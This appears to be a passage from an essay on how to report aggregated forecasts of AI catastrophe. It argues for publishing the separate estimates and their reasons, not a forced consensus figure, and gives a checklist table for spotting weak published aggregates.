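A meeting is a poor way to agree on a probability of AI catastrophe. Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the two camps' views, so a joint figure would probably be a compromise that neither believed. It would be better to publish the five answers, the estimate under each model and the reasons, and to calculate a single figure only when a particular decision depends on it. If journalists are likely to average the answers anyway, the organiser can give the registered estimate and the alternatives in the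 same sentence.

### A checklist for published aggregates

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the event, and by when? | Figures for extinction, collapse and loss of control appear in one list |
| Does the forecast assume new safety measures? | Someone cites a low risk as a reason to cancel the measures that keep it low |
| Who answered, and who declined or dropped out? | The report says "experts" without their fields or the response rate |
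| How far apart were the answers? | There is a mean or median but no spread |
| When did the organiser choose the formula? | The method appears only alongside the result, with no earlier plan |
| If the organiser extremized, from what baseline? | No baseline is given, which usually means 50% |
| If some forecasters count for more, why? | Their "track record" comes from elections or other short-range questions |
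| What do other reasonable methods give? | A single figure, often with a decimal place, and no alternatives |
| Why do the forecasters believe their answers? | The number is the only argument |
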